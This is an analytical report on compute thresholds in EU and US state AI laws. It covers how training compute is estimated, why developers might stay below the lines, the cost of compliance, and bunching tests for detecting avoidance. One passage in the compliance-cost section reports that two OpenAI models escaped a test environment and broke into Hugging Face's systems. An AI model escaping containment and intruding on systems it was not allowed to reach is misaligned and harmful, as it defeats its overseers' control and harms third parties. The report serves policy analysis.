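# Avoiding training-compute thresholds in AI law: how it can be done, detected and prevented

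## Training-compute thresholds and the ways of staying below them

A training-compute threshold is an amount of computation set by law. A company that uses more than that amount to train an artificial intelligence model takes on extra duties, such as notifying a regulator or assessing the model's dangers. According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in the George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, the first threshold to take effect was in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which President Trump revoked on entering office. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have since set their own thresholds by statute.

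The case for basing thresholds on training compute is mostly practical. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) points out that more compute tends to produce a more capable model, that a company can estimate the amount before training starts, and that outsiders such as cloud providers can check it. Large training runs are also expensive, so a high threshold spares small firms. But the paper calls compute an imperfect proxy for risk. It recommends using compute only as a first filter, then testing the model itself to decide what its developer must do next.

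A numerical threshold also has a weakness because the developer (the company that trains the model or has it trained) counts the compute itself and can arrive at a figure below the threshold in several ways, some of them blameless.

### What training compute is and how developers estimate it

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and training uses arithmetic to adjust them until the model predicts its data well. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single addition or multiplication, and training compute is the total number of FLOPs used to make a model.

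Training compute is a count of operations, not a speed, although chip makers advertise speeds in similar units. Heim and Koessler give the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second. Running at that rate for a week, it would perform about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. The law journal article compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled, so the chip's rating corresponds to the car's speed.

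Developers can estimate the total from the model's design. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give this approximation:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is training compute, P the number of parameters, and D the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training data, counting repeats. The six is the approximate number of arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes roughly two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to correct the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

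The Commission offers the formula for "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token. Many large models now use only some of their parameters for each token, and for those P must be the number of active parameters, or the estimate will be too high.

Training a model with 200 billion active parameters on 6 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (6 × 10^12), or 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP. That is 72% of the European threshold of 10^25 and about 7% of the American thresholds of 10^26. The same model would reach the European threshold at about 8.3 trillion tokens and the American ones at about 83 trillion.

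The other common method estimates compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed, and the share of that speed they achieved in practice (utilisation). In one of the Commission's examples, a developer used 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, each with a peak of 989 trillion operations per second. Assuming 50% utilisation, the Commission gets 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. On the same assumptions, the 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP model would need about 4 million chip-hours, or 10,000 chips for 17 days. Because one method uses records of the model's design and data and the other uses records of chip usage, an auditor who can see both can check one estimate against the other.

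### The stages of making a model

Developers first assemble training data. They collect much of it and have existing models write or select other examples, known as synthetic data. Generating this data can itself take a lot of computation. The first long training stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict large amounts of data. Post-training is everything after that, including fine-tuning on smaller, chosen sets of examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and a scoring process rewards the better ones. A developer may also use distillation, which trains a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher" model that the developer or someone else has already trained.

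A count of training compute could stop at the boundary between any two stages. Heim and Koessler recommended stopping after pretraining, partly because fine-tuning then used so little compute. It usually took around 1% of pretraining compute, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of, excluding one small robotics model. Adding 14% to the example above gives 8.2 × 10^24, still below the European threshold. But their figures date from 2024, before long reinforcement-learning runs became common, and a developer that used 40% of its pretraining compute on later stages would push the same model over the threshold.

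Legislators did not follow the recommendation. The EU rule counts cumulative compute, which is the total used across all the stages that a rule treats as part of making one model. The Act's recitals name pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The American definitions cover the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, but do not mention data generation. What should be counted is still disputed, and a later section covers the arguments.

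### The lines as they stand in December 2026

Two of the four laws are in force, and the other two take effect within weeks. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has applied since January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act*. New York rewrote its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act to match California's law. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* repeats California's definition of a frontier model almost word for word and takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Pritzker signed Illinois's law on July 6, 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. It also takes effect on January 1, 2027, but its safety framework and audit duties start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier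 AI Safety Law* (2026).

| Law | Line | Status | What crossing the line triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | Applies since August 2025 | A presumption of systemic risk: notice to the Commission, model evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | In force since January 2026 | A public report with each new model and incident reports; for large developers, also a published safety framework |
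| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Much the same as California; large developers also file a disclosure statement |
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | More than 10^26 operations | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Much the same as California; large developers also file a disclosure statement and, from 2028, undergo yearly independent audits |

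In the three state laws, a developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together have annual revenue above $500 million. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or share its controlling owner. The heavier duties apply only to developers that exceed both this revenue threshold and the training-compute threshold.

In the American definitions, a model must be above 10^26 operations to count as a frontier model, whereas crossing the European threshold only creates a presumption that a model matches the most advanced ones. A provider (the EU's term for the company that places a model on the market) can contest this presumption, but its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold, making it subject to the same duties, if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced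 models. It can also change the threshold through delegated acts.

Duties can begin before training ends. The European Commission expects providers to estimate their total training compute before the large pretraining run starts, and to notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that they will exceed the threshold. California and New York define a frontier developer by the computing power it "has used, or intends to use". The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* omits intended use, which may make it harder to apply to a run that is planned but unfinished. A developer's plans do matter under the other three laws, and they are often the best evidence of why a model ended up above or below the threshold.

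### Five situations that look alike from outside

When a developer stays below the compute threshold, a regulator usually sees a capable model and no filing. In the EU, only providers that have met the systemic-risk requirement, or expect to, submit the notice that includes a compute figure. The state laws require developers to publish details of each new frontier model, including its release date, languages and intended uses, but not its training compute.

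Suppose a European regulator asks five companies how much compute they used to train five such models, and each answers 9 × 10^24 FLOP. The cases below are invented, but the rules applied to them are the Commission's.

**Lawful avoidance.** The company considered a run of 1.2 × 10^25, took legal advice, and settled on a smaller one before it allocated any chips or began training. Its figure is correct on any reading of the rule, and it has broken no duty. If it had started the larger run and then cut it short, its own estimate would have required it to notify the Commission. The case counts as avoidance because the company would have trained for longer without the threshold. Arranging a release date or a division of labour so that no duty applies would also be lawful avoidance, if the arrangement is real and the rule allows it.

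**An aggressive reading of an unclear rule.** The company left out 2 × 10^24 FLOP that it had spent generating training data. The guidelines exclude the generation of synthetic data that is "publicly accessible", and the company had put its data online for anyone who registered and accepted a licence. Whether that counts as public access is arguable. If it does not, the total is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is over the threshold. A case is of this kind when nobody disputes the underlying quantities, but the reading of the rule determines whether the model is over the threshold. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act with authority, so a company can hold such a reading in good faith and turn out to be wrong. Disclosure matters a great deal because it lets the regulator see what the company left out and why, and reject the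 reading if it disagrees.

**Evasion.** The true count is 1.3 × 10^25 on every reading. This is evasion because the company knew the higher number from its own records when it answered. A provider also evades the duty if it knows it has crossed the threshold and never notifies the Commission, even if it gives no false figure. The Commission can then designate the model and may fine the provider (see the section on penalties).

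**Honest error.** This company's true count is 1.1 × 10^25, because its chips ran closer to their peak speed than its engineers had assumed. The count alone does not show whether the underestimate was deliberate. The Commission accepts estimates that are, in the provider's best judgement, accurate to within 30% of the reported figure, so a company that reports 9 × 10^24 can have a true count of up to 1.17 × 10^25, which is over the threshold, and still be within the permitted margin. Signs of honesty are that the company recorded its assumptions beforehand, that its errors on other models fall in both directions, and that it corrected the figure once it had better data. The guidelines tell providers to keep monitoring their compute throughout the model's lifecycle, so an error is no longer innocent if the company notices it and does not correct it. The American definitions state no margin.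 The state laws do protect reasonable statements made in good faith, but only statements about catastrophic risk and safety frameworks, not the operation count.

**Greater efficiency.** The last company needed 9 × 10^24 FLOP for abilities that would have taken twice as much nine months earlier. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* reports about the same pace of algorithmic improvement in language models, equivalent to doubling the compute budget every nine months. If that pace held, abilities that once required 10^26 FLOP would need less than 10^25 after about two and a half years. Heim and Koessler describe this as gradual progress in technique and not "active circumvention". That seems right, because the company would have adopted the better method even without a threshold, and it probably uses the same method on models that are nowhere near one. The company has done nothing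 wrong, so if the model is still dangerous, the remedy is to move the threshold or designate the model.

A training run can stay below a threshold partly through efficiency and partly through deliberate avoidance. A developer whose methods improve can use less compute or train for longer, and a company that always stops just short of 10^25 FLOP, whatever its methods, is probably taking the threshold into account. Developers have trained some capable models below a threshold, and a later section tests whether such runs cluster just under it.

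Heim and Koessler also argue that thresholds are hard to circumvent, because a developer that uses less compute generally gets a weaker and so less risky model. This is sound for a developer that stops training early and keeps the same architecture and training method. But most of the difficulty in drafting a rule comes from operations that the rule fails to count or that a developer fails to report. The argument does not apply to these, because the model keeps whatever it gained from them.

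Some of the facts that separate the five cases are also harder to prove than others. An auditor with access can establish the compute count from technical records. Proving what a company knew requires internal documents, and proving what it would have done without the rule requires a judgement about a training run that never happened. A rule that depends on a company's purpose is therefore much harder to enforce than one that depends on the compute count.

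### The order of decisions for a drafter

Anyone drafting a compute threshold must first decide whether avoidance is worth guarding against. That depends on whether developers gain more from escaping the duties than they lose by training less, and on whether actual training runs show bunching, with unusually many just below the threshold and a gap just above it. If neither is true, a plain definition may be enough, and extra clauses would mainly burden companies that were not trying to avoid the rule.

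If the problem looks real, the drafter next has to decide which operations to count, how to add up training done in stages or with the help of other models, and whose operations they are when several companies take part. These questions come before territorial ones because the drafter must know what activity is regulated, and who carries it out, before choosing the jurisdictional hook, the fact that brings a developer under this particular law. The drafter then sets effective dates and any grandfathering, which exempts existing models or gives them longer to comply. Such choices can stay open after enactment. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, still lists which companies the policy should cover among the decisions California faces.

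A general anti-avoidance clause targets arrangements that meet the wording of a rule but defeat its purpose. It makes sense only after the specific rules exist, since it has to refer to what they were meant to achieve. The last step is enforcement, for which the regulator needs one method to check the figures developers declare and another to find undeclared training runs. The size of the penalties should depend on how often those methods succeed.

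## Judging whether a developer gains by staying below the line

A developer that stays below a compute threshold avoids the cost of the legal duties, any delay they would cause, and the legal risk they create, such as fines for filing an incident report late. But it also ends up with a weaker model and less revenue. Avoidance is worth guarding against only if the developer would gain more than it loses, which depends mostly on how far above the threshold it had planned to train.

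### Which developers a threshold tempts

A compute threshold creates what economists call a notch, a jump in total cost at a threshold. Under California's SB 53, a training run of 1.01 × 10^26 operations brings a company the full set of duties for its size, while a run of 0.99 × 10^26 brings none, although the two models would be almost identical. Most income taxes have no notches, because a higher rate applies only to the income above each bracket's limit, so nobody ends up poorer by earning slightly more.

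Staying below pays when

F > V(planned) − V(below)

Here F is the total cost of the duties, V(planned) is the profit the developer expects from the run it would choose without the rule, and V(below) is the profit from the largest run under the threshold. The difference between the two profits is small for a run planned slightly above the threshold and grows quickly as the planned run gets larger.

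Training lowers a model's loss, which measures how badly the model predicts its data. Part of the loss is irreducible because no model can predict text perfectly. Suppose the rest, the reducible loss, is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.15, an exponent chosen here for illustration. Cutting a planned run from 1.3 × 10^26 to 0.99 × 10^26 operations then raises the reducible loss by about 4%, since (1.3 / 0.99)^0.15 ≈ 1.04. Cutting a planned run of 5 × 10^26 operations to the same size raises it by about 27%.

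We can convert these percentages into money using Heim and Koessler's estimate that the compute for a 10^26 run costs about $70 million, if we assume that each developer had planned the most profitable size of run. At that size, the last 1% of compute is worth what it costs. Since 1% less compute raises reducible loss by 0.15%, each 1% rise in that loss must cost the developer the equivalent of about 6.7% of its planned compute bill.

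| | Planned run of 1.3 × 10^26 | Planned run of 5 × 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in reducible loss after cutting to 0.99 × 10^26 | 4.2% | 27.5% |
| Value lost through the weaker model | $25.3 million | $642 million |
| Compute saved | $21.7 million | $281 million |
| Net loss from cutting | $3.6 million | $361 million |

A developer gains from the smaller cut if the duties cost more than $3.6 million, and from the larger cut only if they cost more than $361 million. The break-even cost is a hundred times higher for the larger cut, although the planned runs differ only by a factor of four.

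The same arithmetic gives the range of planned run sizes for which a developer gains by cutting compute to stay below the threshold. The range depends on the cost of the duties as a share of the compute bill for a run at the threshold. If the duties cost 2% of that bill, cutting is worthwhile only for runs planned at up to about 1.2 times the threshold. At 15%, the limit rises to about 1.5 times, and at 100% to about 2.5 times.

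These figures probably understate what a developer gives up by staying below the threshold. Heim and Koessler assumed a low rental price for chips and left out staff and experiments. A developer that cannot get enough chips, or that is racing a rival, values extra compute at more than its price and so gives up more by cutting it. A model's loss is also only a rough guide to what it can do. Heim and Koessler note that some abilities seem to appear suddenly as loss falls gradually, so a 4% rise in loss could leave a model's abilities almost unchanged or remove the one ability the developer's customers wanted.

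### What the duties cost

The most detailed published estimate of compliance costs for models of this size is The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023). The nonprofit, which was arguing for stricter rules, based its estimate on an early draft of the European duties. It assumed that a company would put five extra people on internal evaluation for at least three months at San Francisco salaries, pay for outside evaluation, and set up technical documentation and a quality management system. Its figures add up to about €980,000 for a model at 10^25 FLOP and €1.4 million for one at 10^26. It put these costs at 0.42% and 0.07% of the total investment in each model.

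Those percentages are low partly because the total includes buying the chips, which the developer can reuse for its next model. If compute is instead priced at Heim and Koessler's rental estimates of $7 million at the European threshold and $70 million at the American ones, the same duties cost about 15% and 2% of the compute bill. The range in which developers are tempted to stay below the line would then reach about 1.5 × 10^25 operations in Europe and 1.2 × 10^26 in the United States. The draft also differs from the final Act, and the estimate leaves out the cost of securing the model against theft.

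Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) give a much higher figure in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, writing that the AI Act could add as much as 17% to development costs, and up to €400,000 for some systems and models. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) repeats the 17% and traces it to a 2021 estimate by Laurer and colleagues. In 2021 the Act was still a proposal with no compute threshold, so the estimate cannot measure the cost of the duties that follow from crossing one.

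American estimates are in hours of work. In 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring quarterly reports from developers of the largest models, under an executive order that President Trump later revoked. The industry association CCIA (2024) called the quarterly schedule too heavy and quoted the department's estimate of 5,000 hours a year across 15 companies, or about 333 hours each. *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US*, from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, compared this with first-year estimates generated by three language models, which ranged from 280 to 1,140 hours.

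Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, used a similar method on the RAISE Act, which then required yearly outside audits and five years of record-keeping. The language models' estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in later years. This is weak evidence, since the models had no compliance records, and Rinehart points out that they disagreed widely. But even 2,810 hours at $200 an hour is about $560,000, or less than 1% of the compute bill for a 10^26 run.

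These estimates cover mainly staff time and evaluators' fees. Security and delay could cost far more. After two of its models escaped a test environment in July 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI tightened security around training and evaluation. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI said this work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research" and needed a meaningful amount of compute. OpenAI gave no figure, and it was responding to its own incident, not to a compute threshold. But the European duties include cybersecurity, so a developer with weak security could face similar costs if it crossed the line.

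Delay matters most for a model that earns a lot. If a developer expects $2 billion from a model in its first year, a two-week delay postpones about $77 million of revenue, more than the whole compute bill for a 10^26 run, though not all of that revenue is lost. The four laws mainly require developers to test, notify, publish and report, not to wait for permission, so the delay comes from whatever work the developer must finish before release and would otherwise have skipped.

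Legislators therefore control much of what a developer gains by staying below the threshold. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* compares the law with SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed. SB 1047 required yearly independent audits and incident reports within 72 hours. SB 53 requires no audits and allows 15 days to report most incidents, so a developer gains less by avoiding it. That gain will grow again when Illinois's audits begin in 2028.

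### Whether avoidance defeats itself

Heim and Koessler argue that a developer using less compute generally gets a weaker and less risky model. Their argument depends partly on a comparison with test scores. A developer can adjust a model to do badly on a particular test without making it much less capable, but cutting compute generally does weaken the model. If the threshold is set where serious danger begins, a developer that stays below it is doing close to what the legislature wanted.

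Developers have reason to make only small cuts. The developer that goes from 1.3 × 10^26 to 0.99 × 10^26 loses little because its model hardly changes, but for the same reason the model is probably about as dangerous as before. Cutting from 5 × 10^26 would reduce the danger much more, but no developer would give up $361 million to avoid a few million dollars of compliance work. Heim and Koessler are therefore right that large-scale avoidance is unattractive, but their argument is little reason to worry less about models just under the line.

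Critics of compute thresholds point out that developers can improve a model without a matching rise in compute. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), which draws on an essay by Sara Hooker, then head of the company's research lab, lists cleaner data, better architectures and training on the outputs of stronger models among the ways to do this. It warns that a fixed number gives developers a reason to "game compute thresholds rather than meaningfully address risks". Yew and colleagues call this "FLOP-gaming" and cite the legal scholar Sandra Wachter on two versions of it: building small models that match large ones, and distilling a model above the threshold into one below it. Heim and Koessler themselves cite estimates that changes made after pretraining can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. A legal threshold gives engineers another reason to look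 for such substitutes for compute.

Companies have designed products to fit a regulatory category before. Yew and colleagues describe how Chrysler set the distance between the wheels of a small car so that American regulators would class it as a light truck, which had to meet less burdensome environmental rules. The wheel spacing presumably mattered little to buyers. Unless it has a good substitute for the extra compute, an AI developer that stays below a threshold gives up more than Chrysler did, because compute greatly affects the quality of a model.

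Cohere's evidence for such substitutes is weaker than it looks. It points out that Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperforms Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. But compute depends on both the number of parameters and the amount of training data, so a small model trained on a lot of data can take more compute than its size suggests. Cohere also sells language models, and some of the small models it praises are its own.

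A more efficient training method leaves a developer that stays below the threshold as far behind a rival that crosses it as before, provided both have the method. If the method made every operation twice as effective, the reducible loss of both runs in the example above (1.3 × 10^26 and 0.99 × 10^26 operations) would fall by about 10%, and the smaller run's loss would still be about 4% higher. This supports Heim and Koessler, because competing for the best model still requires the largest run a company can afford.

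Many developers only need a model that is good enough for a particular use, though, and efficiency gains let them stay below the line with little loss if they can wait a few months. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* reports gains equivalent to doubling compute every nine months. At that pace, a model that takes 1.3 × 10^26 operations to train today would take 0.99 × 10^26 in about three and a half months, and one that takes 5 × 10^26 would fit under the line in about 21 months.

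The same progress makes models below the threshold more dangerous in absolute terms, whether or not anybody is avoiding the rule. Avoidance may still put the developer at a disadvantage, but it no longer keeps the model below the level of danger that legislators had in mind. Hooker and Cohere are right that the threshold erodes in this way. That erosion doesn't show that developers are deliberately keeping models under the threshold, because they would adopt better methods anyway. Yew and colleagues, who chose their examples partly for being economically rational, acknowledged in 2025 that there was little documentation of firms avoiding the Act in practice.

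### What weakens the incentive

Under SB 53, training a single frontier model can be enough to bring a company within the law. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) quotes the definition of a frontier developer as one who has "trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model". A large developer with one such model already needs a safety framework and a way to report incidents. If it keeps its next model below 10^26, it avoids the public report on that model and some of the extra work, but it still needs the framework and the reporting system. JD Supra's *California SB 53* says that the duties for a covered model continue even if later compute use falls below the threshold.

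The Commerce Department's proposed rule (Federal Register, 2024) went further. It would have required a company that had reported once and then stopped meeting the criteria to file seven more quarterly reports confirming that nothing had changed. Dropping below the threshold for one model would therefore have spared the company almost no reporting for nearly two years.

In Europe the heavier duties depend on how each model is classified, so a provider has to decide with every new model whether to stay below the threshold. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable* describes the provider's right to contest the classification. Contesting it is an alternative to training with less compute, but mainly for a company with good evidence that its model is harmless.

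A developer also saves less by staying below the line if it already does voluntarily what the law would require. If a company already tests its models for dangerous abilities and publishes the results, a law requiring this adds only paperwork and the risk of a penalty. The Future Society left existing testing out of its estimate for that reason. According to Rinehart, Assemblymember Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, said it would not require many changes from what the vast majority of AI companies were doing. But Bores was defending the bill, and a company that stays below the line remains free to drop its voluntary practices when money is short or a rival gets ahead.

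Customers can remove some of that freedom. A bank or hospital that buys a model may require in its contract the same test results and security documents that a regulator would. A developer that sells mainly to such customers would do much of the testing and documentation whether or not its model crossed the compute threshold. A developer that sells cheap access to the public has less reason to do this work.

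### Smaller and open-weight developers

The duties cost smaller developers a larger share of their investment. The Future Society's estimate rises from 0.07% of investment at 10^26 FLOP to 1.34% at 10^24, because the investment falls by about 97% but the cost of the duties falls by only about 40%. Evaluation costs somewhat less for a smaller model, but a documentation and quality system costs €360,000 whatever the model's size. A small company is also less likely to have lawyers and evaluators on staff.

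The American laws reduce this burden through their $500 million revenue test. New York's earlier text used compute to decide which developers counted as large, but the amended law uses revenue instead, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A smaller company that crosses 10^26 operations therefore has to do little beyond publishing a report and reporting incidents, so it would gain little by staying below the threshold.

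The European threshold has no such revenue test, and a run at 10^25 FLOP costs about a tenth as much as one at 10^26. Avoidance is therefore most plausible for a mid-sized developer planning a run slightly above 10^25. The temptation also grows as computing gets cheaper. Heim and Koessler report that the computation a dollar buys on machine-learning chips doubles about every 2.1 years. If compute costs halve while the cost of the duties stays the same, the range of temptation in the earlier example widens from 1.5 to about 1.8 times the European threshold, and from 1.2 to about 1.3 times the American ones.

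Open-weight developers, which publish a model's parameters for others to download, can face a larger notch in Europe. The think tank interface explains that providers releasing models under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the transparency requirements unless the model poses systemic risk. A provider that crosses the line therefore loses its exemption and takes on the systemic-risk duties at the same time. Those duties may also be harder to perform, because a developer cannot recall a model that others have already downloaded and altered. But many people who download models want ones small enough to run on their own machines, and a developer serving them may stay below the threshold without thinking about the law.

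The largest developers have the most to lose by training less and can most easily pay for compliance. *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, a 2024 essay from the newsletter Hyperdimensional, likewise expresses little worry that OpenAI or another leading company would hide the scale of its training, and more concern about other actors. But even a large developer may train some models below the American line, because it may also want smaller models that are cheaper to run.

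### OpenAI's request to California

On August 21, 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against the year before. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was the first major AI lab to call for changes to the law. OpenAI wanted the law to require developers to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development. The break-in at Hugging Face had fallen outside the law's disclosure rules, and OpenAI had revealed it voluntarily. The reported proposals did not include moving the compute threshold.

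A company that expected to escape the law by using slightly less training compute would have little reason to ask for this. The request suggests that OpenAI expects the law to cover it and can bear the extra duties, some of which match work it was already doing. The request is weaker evidence than a training decision, because asking for a rule requires almost nothing of the company and the legislature may not agree.

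OpenAI had other reasons to ask. It was under pressure after the break-in, and supporting regulation could reassure officials and investors. The Ukrainian-language article *OpenAI закликає Каліфорнію посилити законопроект про безпеку штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026) reports that the company favours "reverse federalism", in which states adopt compatible rules that could form the basis of a national standard. Darren Kimura, a chief executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, said that competitors may be less able to absorb the costs.

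A company can sincerely want stricter safety rules and also benefit from them in this way. Either motive is weak evidence about a smaller developer planning its first run near 10^26. If California granted the request, the duties would cost that developer more, giving it a stronger reason to stop at 0.99 × 10^26.

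## Testing whether training runs cluster below the line

If developers shrink training runs to escape the rules, their models should bunch just below a threshold. Economists have a standard method for measuring bunching in tax records. Nobody appears to have published a similar test for training compute, and the public data are too sparse and inexact for such a test to find much. A few companies' disclosures and designs are more informative.

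### How economists measure bunching

Emmanuel Saez set out the method in *Do Taxpayers Bunch at Kink Points?* (2010), which examined American tax returns around incomes where the tax rate on the next dollar changes. In 2013 Henrik Kleven and Mazhar Waseem extended it to notches, the sudden jumps in total cost described in the previous section. They used income tax records from Pakistan, where earning just over a bracket's limit raised the tax rate on a person's whole income.

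The test compares the real distribution with an estimate of what it would have been without the threshold. For training compute, the steps would be:

1. Sort the models into narrow bands of compute, each covering a range of, say, 10%.
2. Set aside the bands around the threshold, where developers may have changed their plans, and fit a smooth curve to the number of models in the other bands.
3. Extend the curve across the missing bands to predict how many models each would have held.
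4. Compare the predictions with the real counts.

The last step produces two numbers:

Excess = sum of (actual − predicted) over the bands just below the threshold

Gap = sum of (predicted − actual) over the bands just above it

If avoidance only moves models from above the threshold to below it, the number of extra models below should equal the number missing above. Kleven and Waseem use this equality to decide how far above the threshold the distorted range extends, widening the range until the two numbers match.

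The size of the excess also shows how much compute developers were willing to cut to stay below the threshold. Suppose the curve predicts four models in each 10% band, and the bands below the threshold together hold eight more than predicted. Those eight would have filled two bands above the threshold, so the developer that cut the most had planned a run about 20% over it. By the arithmetic in the previous section, a developer would make that cut if the duties cost about 2% of its compute bill. Researchers could therefore use a good bunching estimate to infer what developers think the duties cost, instead of guessing from compliance estimates.

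The gap just above the line is rarely empty, so even a partial gap can be evidence of avoidance. Kleven and Waseem found that most taxpayers just above a limit stayed there, even where they would have taken home more by earning less. Some presumably did not know the rule, and others could not adjust their income. AI developers may be better informed, but a company will also stay above the line if it planned its run before the law passed or wants the best model it can get.

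Training runs can also cluster below the line for innocent reasons, such as a popular number of chips that happens to produce runs of about 9 × 10^24 FLOP. Researchers can check for this by looking for similar clusters at numbers that no law uses, such as 2 × 10^25, or by comparing models from before and after the law.

Even convincing evidence of a cluster would not show what caused it. Saez found clear bunching at one of the kinks only among the self-employed, who report their own income. Developers likewise count their own compute, so a cluster in their reported figures could mean that they trained with less compute, interpreted the counting rules in their favor, or reported false figures.

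### Known models around the two thresholds

The main public source is a dataset of notable models kept by the research organisation Epoch AI, which estimates the compute of many models whose developers have not published it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) uses these data to estimate that, as of April 2025, about 30 public models were above 10^25 FLOP and two were above 10^26. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) names Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, as the first model in the dataset with an estimate above 10^26.

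Both studies forecast how many models the thresholds would cover. Epoch AI expected about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with about 10 in its low scenario and about 80 in its high one. Kumar and Manning acknowledge that the rules might make companies less willing to release models above a threshold, which would make their forecast too high.

The 2025 counts are useful for a bunching test because they come from before the European duties applied and before California passed SB 53. They show roughly what the distribution looked like without the rules, although the text of the EU Act was already public and some developers may have planned around it.

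Kumar and Manning find that when model size rises tenfold, the total compute spent on models of that size rises by a factor of 8 to 12.6. If each model takes ten times as much compute and the group takes about ten times as much, the number of models stays about the same. So we would expect roughly as many models between 10^25 and 10^26 as in the tenfold range below, spread evenly within each range on a logarithmic scale.

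About 28 models were between the two thresholds in April 2025. If they were spread evenly, about five would fall between 1 and 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, the range where, as estimated in the previous section, a developer might gain by cutting its run to stay below the European threshold. Even if every developer in that range had cut its run, there would have been about five displaced models for a bunching test to detect. The prediction is also imprecise, since Kumar and Manning say it is unclear which standard distribution, if any, fits the historical data.

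Nobody could have run the test at the American line in 2025, because two models are too few to show a gap. The shortage was also to be expected even without a law, since no known training run had reached 10^26 FLOP in 2023. The largest in the data for that year was Google's Gemini Ultra, at about 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

The dataset also lacks some of the data that matters most for a bunching test. Epoch AI had compute figures for only 44 of 70 notable base models from 2023. The dataset excludes unannounced models, and it counts DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 as one model because R1 is a post-trained version of V3. These omissions may not be random, because a developer that has stopped just short of a threshold has more reason than most to keep its compute figure private.

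### How estimation errors hide a cluster

Suppose that without a threshold developers would train 30 models in every tenfold range of compute, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. On average, 5.3 models would fall between 0.67 and 1 × 10^25 FLOP, and another 5.3 between 1 and 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. If every developer in the upper band cut its run to 0.95 × 10^25 FLOP, the lower band would hold an average of 10.6 models and the upper band none, the strongest response the rule could produce in that range.

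Outsiders have only estimates of each model's compute. In the table, a typical error of a factor of two means that about two-thirds of the estimates are between half and double the true figure.

| Typical error in the estimates | Models that appear just below the line | Models that appear just above it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6 | 0 |
| 30% | 6.7 | 4.6 |
| Factor of two | 5.4 | 5.2 |
| Factor of three | 5.3 | 5.3 |
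| No avoidance at all | 5.3 | 5.3 |

When compute estimates are typically wrong by a factor of two, the excess shrinks from five models to less than a fifth of one. Chance alone would move each count up or down by about 2.3. Detecting a difference that small by comparing these two bands would require more than 20,000 models. Even errors of 30% would hide the cluster in a sample of 30 models.

Errors that all run in the same direction can shift a cluster without breaking it up. If every estimate is three times too high, a cluster just below 10^26 appears just below 3 × 10^26, where a test for clustering below 10^26 would miss it. Recent evidence from Anthropic suggests that many public estimates have been too high.

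A regulator could do better by collecting figures from developers, but it would need them for models both above and below the line. European notices cover only models above it, so they could reveal a gap just above the line but not a cluster below it. The Commission can obtain the missing figures because the Act requires most providers of general-purpose models to document their training compute and supply it on request, even for models below the threshold. The American laws have no equivalent requirement, so a state would need to add one to run the test.

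### Anthropic's disclosure of December 4, 2026

The clearest information about models near the American line comes from a developer. In November 2026 OpenAI published its models' pretraining loss over time and suggested that AI companies use such measurements to agree on limits. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026), which included Anthropic's own loss curve. He also disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 had used less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that had advanced the frontier. Many had used "considerably less". He wrote that public estimates of their compute had typically been too high.

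Readers wondered whether the compute figure excluded reinforcement learning, because pretraining loss does not reflect its effects. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish clarified that the figure includes post-training.

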